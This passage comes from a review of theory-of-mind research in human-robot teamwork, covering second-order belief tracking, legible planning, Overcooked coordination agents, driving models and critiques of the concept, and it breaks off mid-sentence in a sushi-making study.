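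The second-order task involved three people and a red cube that everyone had seen in box 1. A leaves, and B moves the cube to box 2. B leaves, and C puts it back in box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2. But neither saw the other move it there, so each thinks the other still believes it is in box 1. As in the sugar-and-milk example, they are mistaken only about each other's beliefs. The robot correctly answered box 1 when asked where A believes that B believes the cube is.

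This was a demonstration of a story that the researchers had first worked out on paper, and they don't report how many times they ran it. The program also assumes that everyone in the room sees everything that happens and that the robot's own beliefs are true. The first assumption would fail if someone was looking at her phone while the cube moved.

Dissing and Bolander also made the robot help people. If someone says she has come for a cube, or reaches into a box, the robot tells her where the cube is, but only if she is wrong about its location. This is useful, but it needs only first-order beliefs. None of their examples of helping uses the second-order beliefs that set the system apart.

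### Letting people see the goal

Second-order reasoning matters more directly when people need to understand what a robot is doing. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* is about legible plans, which make the robot's goal easy to tell apart from other goals it might have. An observer uses first-order theory of mind to infer the robot's goal. To choose a legible plan, the robot has to predict what the observer will infer, which requires second-order theory of mind.

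One example, from around 2021, is a scout robot searching a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors pick up obstacles that the commander's map doesn't show. The shortest route to one room may look to the commander like the start of a route to another. So the robot judges its possible routes on a copy of the commander's map and picks one that leads clearly away from the other rooms, even if that means climbing over obstacles.

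The method predicts the commander's conclusion by asking how efficient the observed steps would be for each possible goal:

efficiency = cost of the cheapest plan for the goal ÷ cost of the cheapest plan for the goal that includes the observed steps

P(steps | goal) ∝ exp(efficiency / τ)

The number τ sets how much inefficient behaviour the observer allows for. Suppose rooms A and B are each ten steps away on the commander's map, and the robot is going to A. If its first few steps would add only one step to a trip to B, the efficiency is 1 for A and 10/11 for B. With τ at 0.1 and both rooms equally likely beforehand, the commander should be 71% sure that the robot is going to A. If the robot instead turns away from B early, so that reaching B would take 16 steps in total while reaching A still takes ten, the commander should be 98% sure.

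To find a legible plan, the robot has an ordinary planning program generate up to 200 plans for its goal. It scores each one by how well a simulated observer would identify the goal at every step, subtracts a penalty for length, and keeps the best. Persiani and Hellström tried this on nine standard planning problems. With 200 plans to choose from and no penalty for length, the most legible plan scored on average 1.54 times as high for legibility as the shortest plan, but was 2.09 times as long. With a moderate penalty, it scored 1.16 times as high and was 1.36 times as long. For stacking blocks, plans chosen without the penalty were impractical, at about six times the necessary length, because the program could raise the score by repeating actions.

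The observers were simulated too. For human evidence, Persiani and Hellström point to a 2015 experiment by Dragan and colleagues, in which people had to act on their prediction of where a robot arm was going. Legible movements made the interaction more fluent and gave people a stronger sense of collaboration. This supports the basic idea, but the person and the robot judged the same movements in the same space, so the experiment didn't test whether a robot can allow for an observer whose map differs from its own.

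### Disagreeing about which plans will work

Two partners can agree on a goal and still disagree about how they can reach it. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a robot that fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or orange juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person may not know this. The robot can let the person choose the drink and then fetch the right container. It can also explain the rule, ask what the person wants, or say that it is planning on coffee.

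The program EPike uses a logic related to the one used on the Pepper robot. Its possible worlds contain sets of rules about which plans are allowed, so it can represent cases where the robot accepts a rule that the person doesn't. EPike then simulates what might happen after each thing the robot could do or say. It predicts the person's choices from her point of view, including what she would expect the robot to do next.

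The program slightly lowers an option's score if the robot talks, multiplying it by 0.9 for an explanation or a question and by 0.85 for announcing an intention. Suppose the robot has to fetch the container first, and the person thinks any drink will do. If the robot silently takes the mug, she is as likely to take juice as coffee, so this option scores about 0.5. Explaining the rule first scores about 0.9, so the robot explains. If she can choose first, the robot can wait and match her choice, which scores about 1, so it has no reason to talk.

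Zhang and Williams compared EPike with a version of an earlier system, Pike, that assumes everyone shares its beliefs. They ran pairs of software agents on tasks such as making breakfast, solving word puzzles, and search and rescue. In randomly generated tasks, EPike failed less often than Pike whatever the time limit, and it succeeded more often when it had enough time. When EPike didn't succeed, it had usually run out of time before finding a good action. Its running time grew quickly as the partners' beliefs diverged.

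The drink example again depends mostly on a first-order belief, what the person thinks about the rule. The program uses higher-order reasoning when it predicts what she expects of the robot, but the comparison with Pike doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of reasoning, because Pike lacked both. No people took part, so the partners always reasoned as the program expected.

### When deeper reasoning pays

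Simulations can at least show how much each further order adds, because researchers can give otherwise identical agents different depths of reasoning. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) did this in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, using Colored Trails, a trading game on a board of coloured tiles. To step onto a tile, a player has to give up a chip of the same colour. Two bidders each offer a third player, the responder, a swap of chips, and the responder takes the better offer or neither. Players score points for reaching their goals and for any chips they have left.

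A zero-order bidder learns from experience which offers the responder accepts. A first-order bidder puts itself in the other players' places to work out what they would do. A second-order bidder considers that its rival may be doing the same.

When the board and goals stayed fixed and the rival bidder was zero-order, a zero-order bidder gained about 15 points from trading and a first-order bidder gained 16.8. Reasoning beyond first order added nothing. When the rival also used theory of mind, second-order bidders did better than first-order bidders, and third-order bidders did better still. Fourth-order bidders had no further advantage.

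For a robot meant to help someone, the responder's results are more interesting. The responder gained 21.4 points when both bidders were zero-order and 28.1 when both were second-order. Each bidder's gain fell from 15.0 to 14.4, so the three players together gained about 57 points instead of 51. Third-order reasoning did not increase the group's total any further. The second-order bidders made better offers only when they expected their rival to do so, not out of kindness.

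The benefits grew when the game became less predictable. With a new board and new goals in every round, zero-order bidders couldn't learn anything useful and gained nothing, while a first-order bidder facing a zero-order bidder gained 22 points. Second- and third-order reasoning still helped, but by far the largest improvement came from moving from zero to first order.

Higher-order theory of mind may therefore help less in teamwork. De Weerd and colleagues note that earlier simulations found smaller benefits in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Their results suggest that this is because partners try to be predictable, while competitors try not to be, so there is less need for deep reasoning. The woman in the kitchen, for example, has no reason to hide which cupboard she is going to. In an earlier version of Colored Trails, where two players took turns making offers on the same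 board, higher-order theory of mind didn't raise scores.

How deeply a robot needs to reason also depends on how deeply people reason about their partners. De Weerd and colleagues cite estimates from one-off strategic games in which people reasoned, on average, 1.5 steps ahead or only about half a step. But people can reason further ahead when a game rewards it. In the Mod game, a competitive game like a much larger version of rock-paper-scissors, players adjusted their depth of reasoning to that of their software opponents. In an experiment reported in 2017, people who knew they were playing against second- and third-order agents reasoned at up to fourth order, which improved their results.

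The depth of a person's reasoning isn't fixed, and a robot's behaviour could change it. This matters a good deal when the two are competing. If they are cooking together, a robot that makes its partner wonder what it thinks she believes about the sugar would probably make her task harder.

### What people think a robot understands

A robot needs second-order theory of mind only if people think about what it knows or believes. They clearly do, and some also credit robots with second-order theory of mind. *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 155 people watched a video of a Pepper robot keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. In the video, a person deliberately distracted the robot and moved the ball while the robot was looking away. Participants then predicted whether the robot would find the ball.

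Nineteen per cent predicted that it would. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants implicitly assumed the robot realised the person was trying to deceive it. That interpretation is reasonable, but participants could also have made this prediction because they thought the robot had another way of sensing the ball.

Afterwards, participants played a game in which a virtual version of the robot made offers about how to divide resources. Thellman and de Graaf report in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that those who had credited the robot with second-order beliefs were less willing to accept its unfair offers. Perhaps an unfair offer is more annoying from a robot that seems to know what it is doing. Yet the same people didn't rate its second-order reasoning more highly when asked directly. Seeing the robot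 find the ball, by contrast, changed people's explicit ratings but not how they played.

Thellman and de Graaf conclude that people may expect more of robots than robots can deliver, since robots mostly act on beliefs about objects rather than minds. A robot with second-order theory of mind could help by detecting when a person wrongly assumes it has noticed her trick or hint, and correcting her. But the results also raise a problem for measuring such robots by questionnaire, because what people said about the robot's mind didn't match how they treated it.

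### Studies with human partners

A second-order robot must first estimate correctly what people expect it to do. Parekh and colleagues argue that earlier systems get this wrong by assuming that people predict every turn of the wheel. Their system sorts a robot's recent movements into a few patterns, such as staying in lane or merging in front, and assumes that people predict the robot's next moves from the pattern. In a driving task and an obstacle course, its estimates were closer to participants' actual predictions than those of existing methods. These results don't show whether a car that used the estimates would share the road any better.

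Callaghan and colleagues went further in 2026 by letting the estimate shape what the agent said. Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards differed in colour, fill, number and shape. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. People tend to teach such a rule by showing more and more red and blue cards. They neglect the cards that would show the learner that shape, for instance, doesn't matter, so they can easily overestimate what the learner has understood.

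The second-order learner kept an estimate of what the teacher thought it knew, and told her when this differed enough from what it actually knew. For example, it might say that she seemed to want it to learn that the rule depended on shape, but that the rule could still depend on fill. A zero-order learner could say only how confident it was about some part of the rule. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also let zero-order learners make two statements at a time, either when the second-order model would have done so or at random.

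The analysis covers 30 people, each of whom taught all three learners. They chose more informative cards when teaching the second-order learner, and their ratings suggest that they found its feedback more useful. The conditions differed even after single-statement replies, which took the same form for every learner (p < 0.002). So the benefit came at least partly from the learner choosing the right moment to say more.

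Callaghan and colleagues left out a first-order learner because in this task it would have behaved exactly like a zero-order one. The teacher always knows the rule, so modelling her beliefs about it adds nothing. In that sense, the study shows that second-order reasoning did better than first-order reasoning could have. But the task could not show whether first-order theory of mind is useful, and it involved a learner on a screen and no physical teamwork. More informative cards should also shorten the lesson, but their informativeness measures the teaching, not how soon the learner gets the rule.

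### Allowing for what the person can see

*Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test on a physical robot, though it doesn't use the term "theory of mind". It studies a robot arm that a person steers with a gamepad, as someone with a motor impairment might do to eat dinner. The robot infers from the person's inputs whether they want, say, the fork or the spoon, and takes over part of the movement.

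The researchers first tested a screen that shows the robot's current belief about the person's goal as percentages. In an online study with 25 people and a laboratory study with ten, participants gave the robot less input when they could see the screen. They were more likely to let go when the robot had identified their goal correctly and to step in when it hadn't.

A robot that doesn't allow for this will misread its partner. Hoegerman and colleagues therefore changed its model of her. In the standard model, each input has a cost for each possible goal, and the robot assumes that she prefers inputs with a low cost:

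cost = change in distance to the goal + effort

When she can see the robot's belief, the model becomes:

cost = change in distance to the goal + (robot's displayed probability for that goal) × effort

The lower the probability the robot shows for her goal, the more reason she has to make an effort. Suppose the screen shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, and she pushes the arm one unit towards the spoon without changing its distance from the fork. If the robot uses the standard model and weights costs in the simplest way, its probability for the spoon rises to 40%. With the new model it rises to 55%, because she pushed against a belief she could see. When she lets go, the robot treats this as approval and gradually takes over more of the movement.

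This is a limited form of second-order theory of mind. The robot represents what she believes about its belief, but it assumes that she has read the screen correctly. It therefore couldn't handle the sugar-and-milk example, in which she is wrong about what it knows.

Twelve people then used the arm to fetch salt or pepper, handle a can of drink, and bring a spoon or fork to a plate. They worked with the standard robot, the standard robot with the screen, and the new robot with the screen. The comparison between the last two matters most because both show the same kind of information, but only the new robot allows for the person having seen it. In all three tasks, people gave significantly fewer inputs with the new robot and finished sooner. They also found it easier to control and better at predicting their goals.

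This evidence has some problems. The new robot also had a new rule for taking over control when the person let go, so its advantage may have come from that rule and not from its new model of the person. The paper reports one significance test per task for the number of inputs and doesn't specify which of the two standard robots the new one was compared with. There were only twelve participants, and ten of them had worked with robots before. Still, the study measured how much work people had to do, and the difference was large enough to show up even with so few participants.

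A search found no experiments that directly compare how well first- and second-order robots perform tasks with human partners. Researchers have studied mutual theory of mind, in which a person and an agent model each other, in a cooking game, but with a software agent rather than a robot. A direct comparison would need a task in which people can be wrong both about the world and about what the robot knows, so that both orders of reasoning could be useful. The kitchen task would work if participants sometimes moved the sugar when they thought the robot wasn't looking.

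## The case for simpler partner models, or none

A robot can work well with someone if it predicts what she will do next, even if it can't tell why. After watching enough people make tea, it might learn that someone who has filled the kettle usually goes for a cup next, and fetch the milk in the meantime. It wouldn't need to represent her desire for tea or her beliefs about the cupboards. The case for simpler partner models is that such predictions are enough for a lot of teamwork, while inferring beliefs takes computation and adds new ways to be wrong. Some agents have no separate model of their partner at all.

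Much of the evidence from human partners comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen.

### Training with an imitation of human players

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version of the game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, as often as they can before time runs out. Both get the same reward. One of the five kitchens is so cramped that the players easily collide, and in another neither player can serve a soup alone.

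By then, AI agents had beaten human experts at games such as Go through self-play, which means learning by playing against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues argued that this success wouldn't carry over to teamwork. An agent that expects perfect play does better than it planned if its opponent makes a mistake, but if its partner makes one, both do worse. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes a choice that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1 point because its partner chooses badly.

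Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, then trained a small neural network to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. The network takes in facts such as where the nearest onion is and how full the pots are, and gives a probability for each of the six actions a player can take. This partner model does not explicitly represent beliefs or goals. A second agent then played alongside the imitation and learned by trial and error how to score well with it. Once trained, the second agent no longer needs the imitation, because it has learned habits that suit a human-like partner.

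Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent trained with the imitation scored significantly higher than a self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent from a population of AI agents that had trained together (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the other kitchens.

The researchers also noticed that the agents played differently. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, so it sometimes waited there for soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it would go round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agent trained with the imitation used both pots and often adapted to the person's route.

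The agent trained with an imitation of human play had a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is because people learned the self-play agents' habits and worked around them. The imitation couldn't learn during a game, so the agent trained with it never learned to benefit from a partner who does. A planning program that used the imitation got stuck in loops when tested with a slightly different imitation of human play. A rough model of people may therefore be accurate enough for training an agent but not for planning.

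### Varied partners instead of human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results but thought it unlikely. The imitation behaved more erratically than a self-play partner, so the agent may have learned to cope with a wider range of situations, whether or not its partner resembled a human. This explanation looked more plausible two years later, when *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) reported a better partner trained only with varied AI agents.

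Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts by training 32 agents separately through self-play, so that each settles on its own habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The researchers save a copy of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, giving 96 partners that range from useless to expert. A new agent then learns to score well with all of them. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

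Training with the early, less skilled copies more than doubled the agent's score. When Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with an imitation of human play, the pair delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained without those copies. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further improvement.

In the main study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any rival agent, including one trained by Carroll's method (p < 0.001). People also preferred it to each rival (p < 0.05). The comparison may be a little unfair to Carroll's method, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five human games per kitchen instead of about 16. Still, their imitations of human play scored higher than Carroll's in three of the five kitchens.

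One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", though nobody had designed the agents to represent what a person knows or wants. In the ratings, people preferred the agent trained by Carroll's method to one from a population that had trained together, although teams delivered similar numbers of soups with either agent.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the game gives a robot little to gain from inferring beliefs and goals. Everything in the kitchen is visible, so a player has little chance to form a false belief about where the onions are. Both players also share a known, fixed reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't infer human preferences in general and may produce poor partners if people care about something other than the reward. More complex games might also require an unrealistically large population of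 partners.

### What happened to the method since

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives a hypothetical example of this problem. A person dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes, but an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play ignores this and adds onions to the pot, which makes a worthless soup. The paper's remedy is to train the agent with partners who have unusual preferences. The agent then needs no explicit representation of goals, because it has practised with partners who prefer tomatoes. But this works only for preferences that the researchers thought to include, or similar ones.

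*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) instead trains an agent with partners that follow different conventions, such as going round the kitchen clockwise or anticlockwise. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, this was the only method to beat the average score of people paired with an expert human (p = 0.045). This is a narrow result from one kitchen. The researchers also examined 5,000 moments from the games and could match fewer than half to a single convention with a probability above 50%. So an agent that relied only on identifying its partner's convention would often have been unsure which one the partner was following.

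A team can also score well while dividing the work badly. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with simulated partners that did only part of the job. Some served soup but never fetched onions. With these partners, an agent trained with PopGen's more varied population put about five onions in the pot per game. The Fictitious Co-Play agent stuck to putting soup in dishes, and did little when its partner was already doing that.

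Researchers have continued to test successors with people in 2026. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that practice in many kitchens might force agents to learn more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use. The study's 73 participants played with six kinds of agent and rated, among other things, how often each agent got in their way. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) had 30 participants, some in teams of two people and one agent. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) recorded collisions as well as people's ratings of the teamwork. Collision counts and ratings are useful because a team's score alone doesn't show whether the person had to keep stepping aside.

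### Three ways to deal with another driver

The Overcooked studies didn't compare their agents with one that explicitly models goals. Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues made this comparison in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019), testing three approaches with a simulated self-driving car and a simulated human driver.

The model-free car learns what to do by trial and error, without predicting the driver. The black-box car uses a neural network to predict the driver's next moves, then plans around them:

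predicted moves = f(recent movements of both cars, their positions, the robot's plan)

The theory-of-mind car assumes that the driver is trying to maximise a reward:

reward = θ₁ × forward progress − θ₂ × closeness to other cars − θ₃ × closeness to lane edges − …

The car learns the weights of the driver's reward function by watching the driver, and predicts that the driver will make the moves that earn the highest reward. This is a fairly limited form of theory of mind, because it represents what the driver wants but not any false beliefs the driver holds, and it assumes that the driver knows the car's plan.

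In the first version of the experiment, the robot car started behind the driver and did best by getting the driver to make room. The theory-of-mind car needed the least data and could learn from recordings of driving alone. The black-box car failed when it had only recordings, but almost matched the theory-of-mind car once it could practise with the driver. The model-free car needed far more data than either.

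The researchers then changed the simulated driver so that the theory-of-mind car's assumptions were wrong. The car still learned a useful model when the only error was in how the driver predicted the robot. When the driver's behaviour departed too far from the assumptions, the black-box car did better, provided it had enough practice. Choudhury and colleagues attribute this to a familiar trade-off in machine learning, in which built-in assumptions help when data are scarce, even if they aren't quite right, but limit the model when data are plentiful.

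A 2020 revision of the paper complicates this conclusion. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues realised that the first task was too easy, because most wrong predictions had the driver moving out of the way and so still led to the right plan. In the new task, trucks block two of three lanes, and the robot does best by merging in front of the driver in the third lane. This works only if the robot predicts that the driver will slow down to let it in.

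The black-box car didn't learn to do this even with practice. It began by predicting that the driver wouldn't react, so it waited for the driver to pass. It therefore never collected data on drivers making room, which could have corrected its prediction. It succeeded only after the researchers gave it examples of the best behaviour, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the other car. The theory-of-mind car could merge from the start because its model already assumed that drivers avoid collisions.

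Swamy and colleagues also tried eight kinds of driver that broke the assumptions, such as drivers with blind spots and drivers who panicked. In most cases the black-box car's performance caught up with the theory-of-mind car's, but it never exceeded it. With an aggressive driver, a wrong prediction helped the theory-of-mind car. It expected the driver to slow down a lot. Its planner looked only a few steps ahead, and the mistake happened to push it into a merge that proved useful later. The researchers still expect black-box models to perform better in general, given enough of the right data.

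They also tested cars trained with the original driver on the altered drivers, without further training. The theory-of-mind car usually performed better. Together, the two versions support using theory of mind when data are scarce or partners vary, and a black box when the robot can practise a lot with people who don't fit the assumptions. But all the drivers were programs, and the researchers chose how those programs would break the assumptions.

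Fictitious Co-Play is also model-free, and it probably succeeded where the model-free car did poorly because it had enough practice for its task. An Overcooked agent can play with simulated partners for as long as its designers like, and moving between squares takes much less fine control than steering a car into a gap. A robot that had to learn from real people would be in a worse position than either.

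### Modelling a single trait

A partner model can also be explicit but very small. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (2016), Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues built a robot that infers only how willing a person is to adapt to it. The robot and a person have to carry a table out of a room and can turn it either way. Having the robot face the door is better, because its sensors can then detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way. If they try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

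The model calls the person's willingness to adapt α. It is the probability that she will switch to the robot's direction after they disagree. The robot considers five possible values, from 0 (she never switches) to 1 (she always does), and updates their probabilities from what she does. If she sticks to her own direction:

P(α | she sticks) ∝ (1 − α) × P(α)

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for each value of α. After she sticks to her direction once, the probabilities for α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The robot's average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If she had switched, it would have risen to 0.75. (The full model also allows for occasional random moves.) The robot keeps pushing for the better direction while its estimates suggest she may switch, and follows her direction when they suggest she won't.

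The robot doesn't model why its partner prefers her way. It tracks which way she is trying to turn the table, which is close to representing an intention, but it gets this directly from her last three moves. Using three moves worked better than using one. In a pilot study with 30 people, a version that remembered only one move switched back and forth with its partner in 23% of cases, like two pedestrians who keep stepping the same way. When the person went back to her original direction, the robot mistook this for adapting.

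The main study analysed data from 69 people, who worked with a simulated robot online by clicking buttons. All of them had initially preferred the worse direction. Some worked with the adaptive robot, some with a robot that never gave in, and the rest with one that learned their preference by swapping roles with them. With the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better direction, against 26% with the role-swapping robot (p = 0.036). Everyone whose robot never gave in changed to the better direction, because they couldn't finish otherwise, but they trusted their robot less than the adaptive group trusted theirs (p = 0.048). Satisfaction did not differ significantly between these two groups.

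These are good results for a model with one hidden number. People who wouldn't change direction said the adaptive robot "attempted to anticipate my moves" and "understood which way I wanted to go". But the designers had told the robot which direction was better and given it only two strategies. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect people to behave in more complex ways when they think about a long history together or about each other's beliefs. The robot also couldn't tell a stubborn person from one who simply didn't know about its sensors and might have been persuaded by an explanation.

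### How people coordinate without reading minds

Research on people gives some support to such modest models. Vesper and colleagues review a larger body of work that includes the jumping and key-pressing experiments described earlier. On one account they discuss, people acting together need to represent only the shared goal and the fact that they will reach it with someone else, not what each believes about the other's plans. This could explain how young children manage to act jointly.

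Much of the remaining coordination may depend on predicting movement. When people watch someone act, they seem to use their own experience of making similar movements to predict what comes next. Expert football players, for example, are better than novices at telling from a kicker's body where the ball will go. A robot has no experience of moving a human body, but it could learn to predict a hand's path from recordings.

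Shared attention helps too. In joint search experiments, pairs found the target faster when each person knew where the other was looking, whether that information came through sight, sound or touch. Partners who hold the same object can also feel what the other is doing. Pairs balancing a pole together increased the forces they passed to each other, which gave both a clearer signal.

People also make themselves easier to predict. In some studies, only one partner, the leader, knew which object to aim for. Leaders raised their hands higher than necessary, which helped their partners recognise the target. Movement can therefore sometimes give a partner information they lack. A robot could copy this by exaggerating every reach, without the second-order reasoning behind Persiani and Hellström's legible plans.

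This research is limited as evidence against theory of mind. Vesper and colleagues deliberately focus on adults acting together in real time in a shared space, and do not cover conversation or strategic cooperation. Some of the brain areas involved in monitoring a partner's performance are also active when people think about others' minds. Predicting movement also doesn't help in the salt jar example, because a mistaken reach looks the same as a deliberate one.

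### Objections to the idea of theory of mind

Some philosophers and psychologists object to the idea that people understand each other mainly by inferring mental states. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee et al., 2026) summarises interactive and enactive accounts, which hold that people often don't need to represent each other's mental states in everyday encounters. On these accounts, people directly perceive what others are doing, respond with their own bodies, and make sense of the situation together as it unfolds. For example, someone carrying a sofa with another person can feel through its weight that the other is slowing down, and she needs no other information to slow down too.

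Wang and colleagues also held 13 design sessions with 26 people who develop AI products in the United States. They conclude that a separate component that infers mental states is unlikely to work well in everyday products, because mental states depend on the situation, change from moment to moment and differ between people. They would rather build the ability into a product's existing functions and let it adjust continually to the user. Their criticism applies more to one-off inference than to representing mental states. The sessions dealt with imagined products, so they provide no evidence about which design performs better.

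Philosophers also disagree about whether working with a robot counts as joint action. Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022), in *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, note that most accounts require the partners to understand each other. Existing robots mostly just predict what people will do, and this often seems to work. The philosopher Johanna Seibt responds by recognising forms of social interaction in which one side lacks the abilities of a full partner. Schleidgen and Friedrich reject this because it would lower moral standards or create double standards, and conclude that people and robots don't yet interact jointly in the proper sense. That may matter for how people ought to treat robots, but it doesn't affect whether prediction is enough for a robot to help someone carry a table through a door.

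Elmadagli and Renoux (2026) attack theory of mind more directly. In *Theory of Whose Mind?*, presented at alt.HRI, a track for unconventional papers at the main conference on human-robot interaction, they argue that roboticists should abandon the concept. They object that psychologists developed it largely by claiming that autistic people lack it. Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, and some non-autistic people fail them. The tests also depend heavily on language, and higher scores don't lead to better parent or teacher ratings of social adjustment.

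Elmadagli and Renoux point instead to what the autistic scholar Damian Milton calls the double empathy problem. Autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other, so the difficulty isn't a defect on one side. In experiments that support this idea, non-autistic people misread autistic people's mental states from their behaviour. If most people in a robot's training data glanced at a jar when they wanted it, the robot may misread someone who uses eye contact and gaze differently. This risk applies as much to imitating human play as to modelling beliefs explicitly.

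However, Elmadagli and Renoux "fully agree" that collaboration requires handling false beliefs and taking another's perspective. They want researchers to continue this work without calling it theory of mind or treating it as the basis of social intelligence. Their paper therefore doesn't support building robots that ignore what people believe.

### Using theory of mind only when needed

van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, accept the aim but criticise how researchers pursue it. Verbrugge also worked on the Colored Trails simulations, which found benefits from higher-order theory of mind, so this is criticism from within the field. The paper, a draft from February 2025, describes four misconceptions.

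The first is that people have a single theory-of-mind module and robots should have one too. Brain studies instead find activity in many regions, which vary with the task. The paper lists Devin and Alami's robot among the systems that put all theory-of-mind reasoning in one unit. The brain studies show that such robots differ from people, but not that they work badly, and according to the paper they do handle the problems they were built for.

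The second misconception, that every social interaction needs advanced theory of mind, matters most for coordination. If a man in a hot office asks a colleague to open the window, she may do it out of habit. She starts to wonder why he asked only when she notices that he is sitting closer to the window. van der Meulen and colleagues argue that people mostly follow habitual scripts like this and start reasoning about minds when something doesn't fit. They recommend that AI systems do the same.

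There is some evidence that experience can replace explicit reasoning about a partner. A statistical model trained on records of people playing Colored Trails performed about as well as agents with explicit theory of mind up to second order. In cooperative counting tasks, partners had to think about each other to find a strategy that worked, but once they had found one, they no longer needed to do so as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same.

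The third misconception is that all theory of mind is the same. The paper disputes this by citing differences between cultures, the double empathy problem, and the fact that a robot senses the world differently from any human. The fourth is that current AI systems already have theory of mind. In response, the paper gives the familiar warning that passing written tests doesn't show an ability to deal with people, though the language models it discusses date from 2025 or earlier.

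The advice to use scripts first would suit a kitchen robot, which could save a lot of computation on ordinary days. But the robot would have to know when to stop following the script. If the woman reaches for the jar of salt as she does every morning, her behaviour looks normal, and only a robot that has kept a record of what she saw would notice anything wrong. So it might need to track her beliefs, or at least what she has missed, even if it seldom reasons about them.

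### What a learned model may represent

Supporters of explicit models can also question whether the simpler agents are as simple as they look. The Fictitious Co-Play agent has a memory and must respond differently to partners who behave differently. To do this well, it may have learned to represent something like a partner's skill or intended route, although nobody designed it to. The same could be true of the statistical Colored Trails model.

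As with ToMnet, behaviour alone often can't settle the question. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of a woman who opens a door for a colleague. She may have worked out what he wants, or she may always open doors, and he can't tell which. The difference doesn't affect the team's results on that occasion, but it matters when circumstances change, because a habit may fail where an understanding of his goal would still help. The driving study ran this kind of test with its altered drivers, and the explicit model usually transferred better.

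The two approaches can also be combined. Carroll and colleagues suggested using theory of mind to build more realistic simulated partners, then adding them to the population an agent trains with. The agent would benefit from assumptions about beliefs and goals during training without having to infer them during the game. Swamy and colleagues proposed relying on theory of mind while data are scarce and giving the model more freedom as data accumulate.

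Hidden information is another reason to restore some partner modelling. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a cooking game in which players make burritos and see only part of the kitchen. Its agent predicts what its partner intends to do, which is still much less modelling than tracking the partner's beliefs. The researchers tested the agent with people who could also see only part of the kitchen.

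## Whether belief tracking improves results in work with robots

Most of the belief-tracking robots described so far have worked only with simulated partners or with people who rated them afterwards. Shekhar and colleagues, for example, had people try a related planner, but that study didn't test reasoning about beliefs. In 2024 they were still evaluating the planner that does reason about beliefs. To find out whether such reasoning improves a team's results, researchers need to measure mistakes or time on a job hard enough for people to lose track of things.

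### Making sushi with a robot arm

Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange (2021), in *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation*, had people make virtual sushi with a UR5, a robot arm built to share a workspace with humans. The sushi appeared on a large wall display, and the person and the arm pressed physical buttons for actions such as taking an ingredient, cutting it or putting it on the assembly board.

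The task resembles Overcooked but was deliberately difficult. Each order took about 15 actions, and two were open at a time. Participants had to remember six recipes because an order showed only the finished dish. Some kinds of fish and shellfish looked alike. Most locations held only one item, so partners who started on different orders soon got in each other's way. These difficulties gave participants plenty of chances to form false beliefs, whereas Devin had to call participants out of the room to make them miss something.

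A participant could be wrong about what was in any of ten locations, or about an ingredient or preparation step in any of the recipes. These possibilities combine in about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ ways, so the researchers' program estimated the person's belief about each location and each recipe separately. It represented each estimate as a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how sure the program is about the probabilities the person assigns.

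Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the person was looking. When she looked at the cutting board, the program updated its estimate of what she believed was on it. It also used her actions to estimate her beliefs, as in Bayesian theory of mind. For instance, if she took the wrong shellfish, the program raised the probability that she was mistaken about the recipe.

### When the robot should speak

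The robot could send two kinds of message. It could show the current recipe, or it could highlight a location and what was in it. Each message counted as a cost of 1.5 actions, to allow for the time and attention it would take from the person. The rule was to send a message only if it would probably save more than that:

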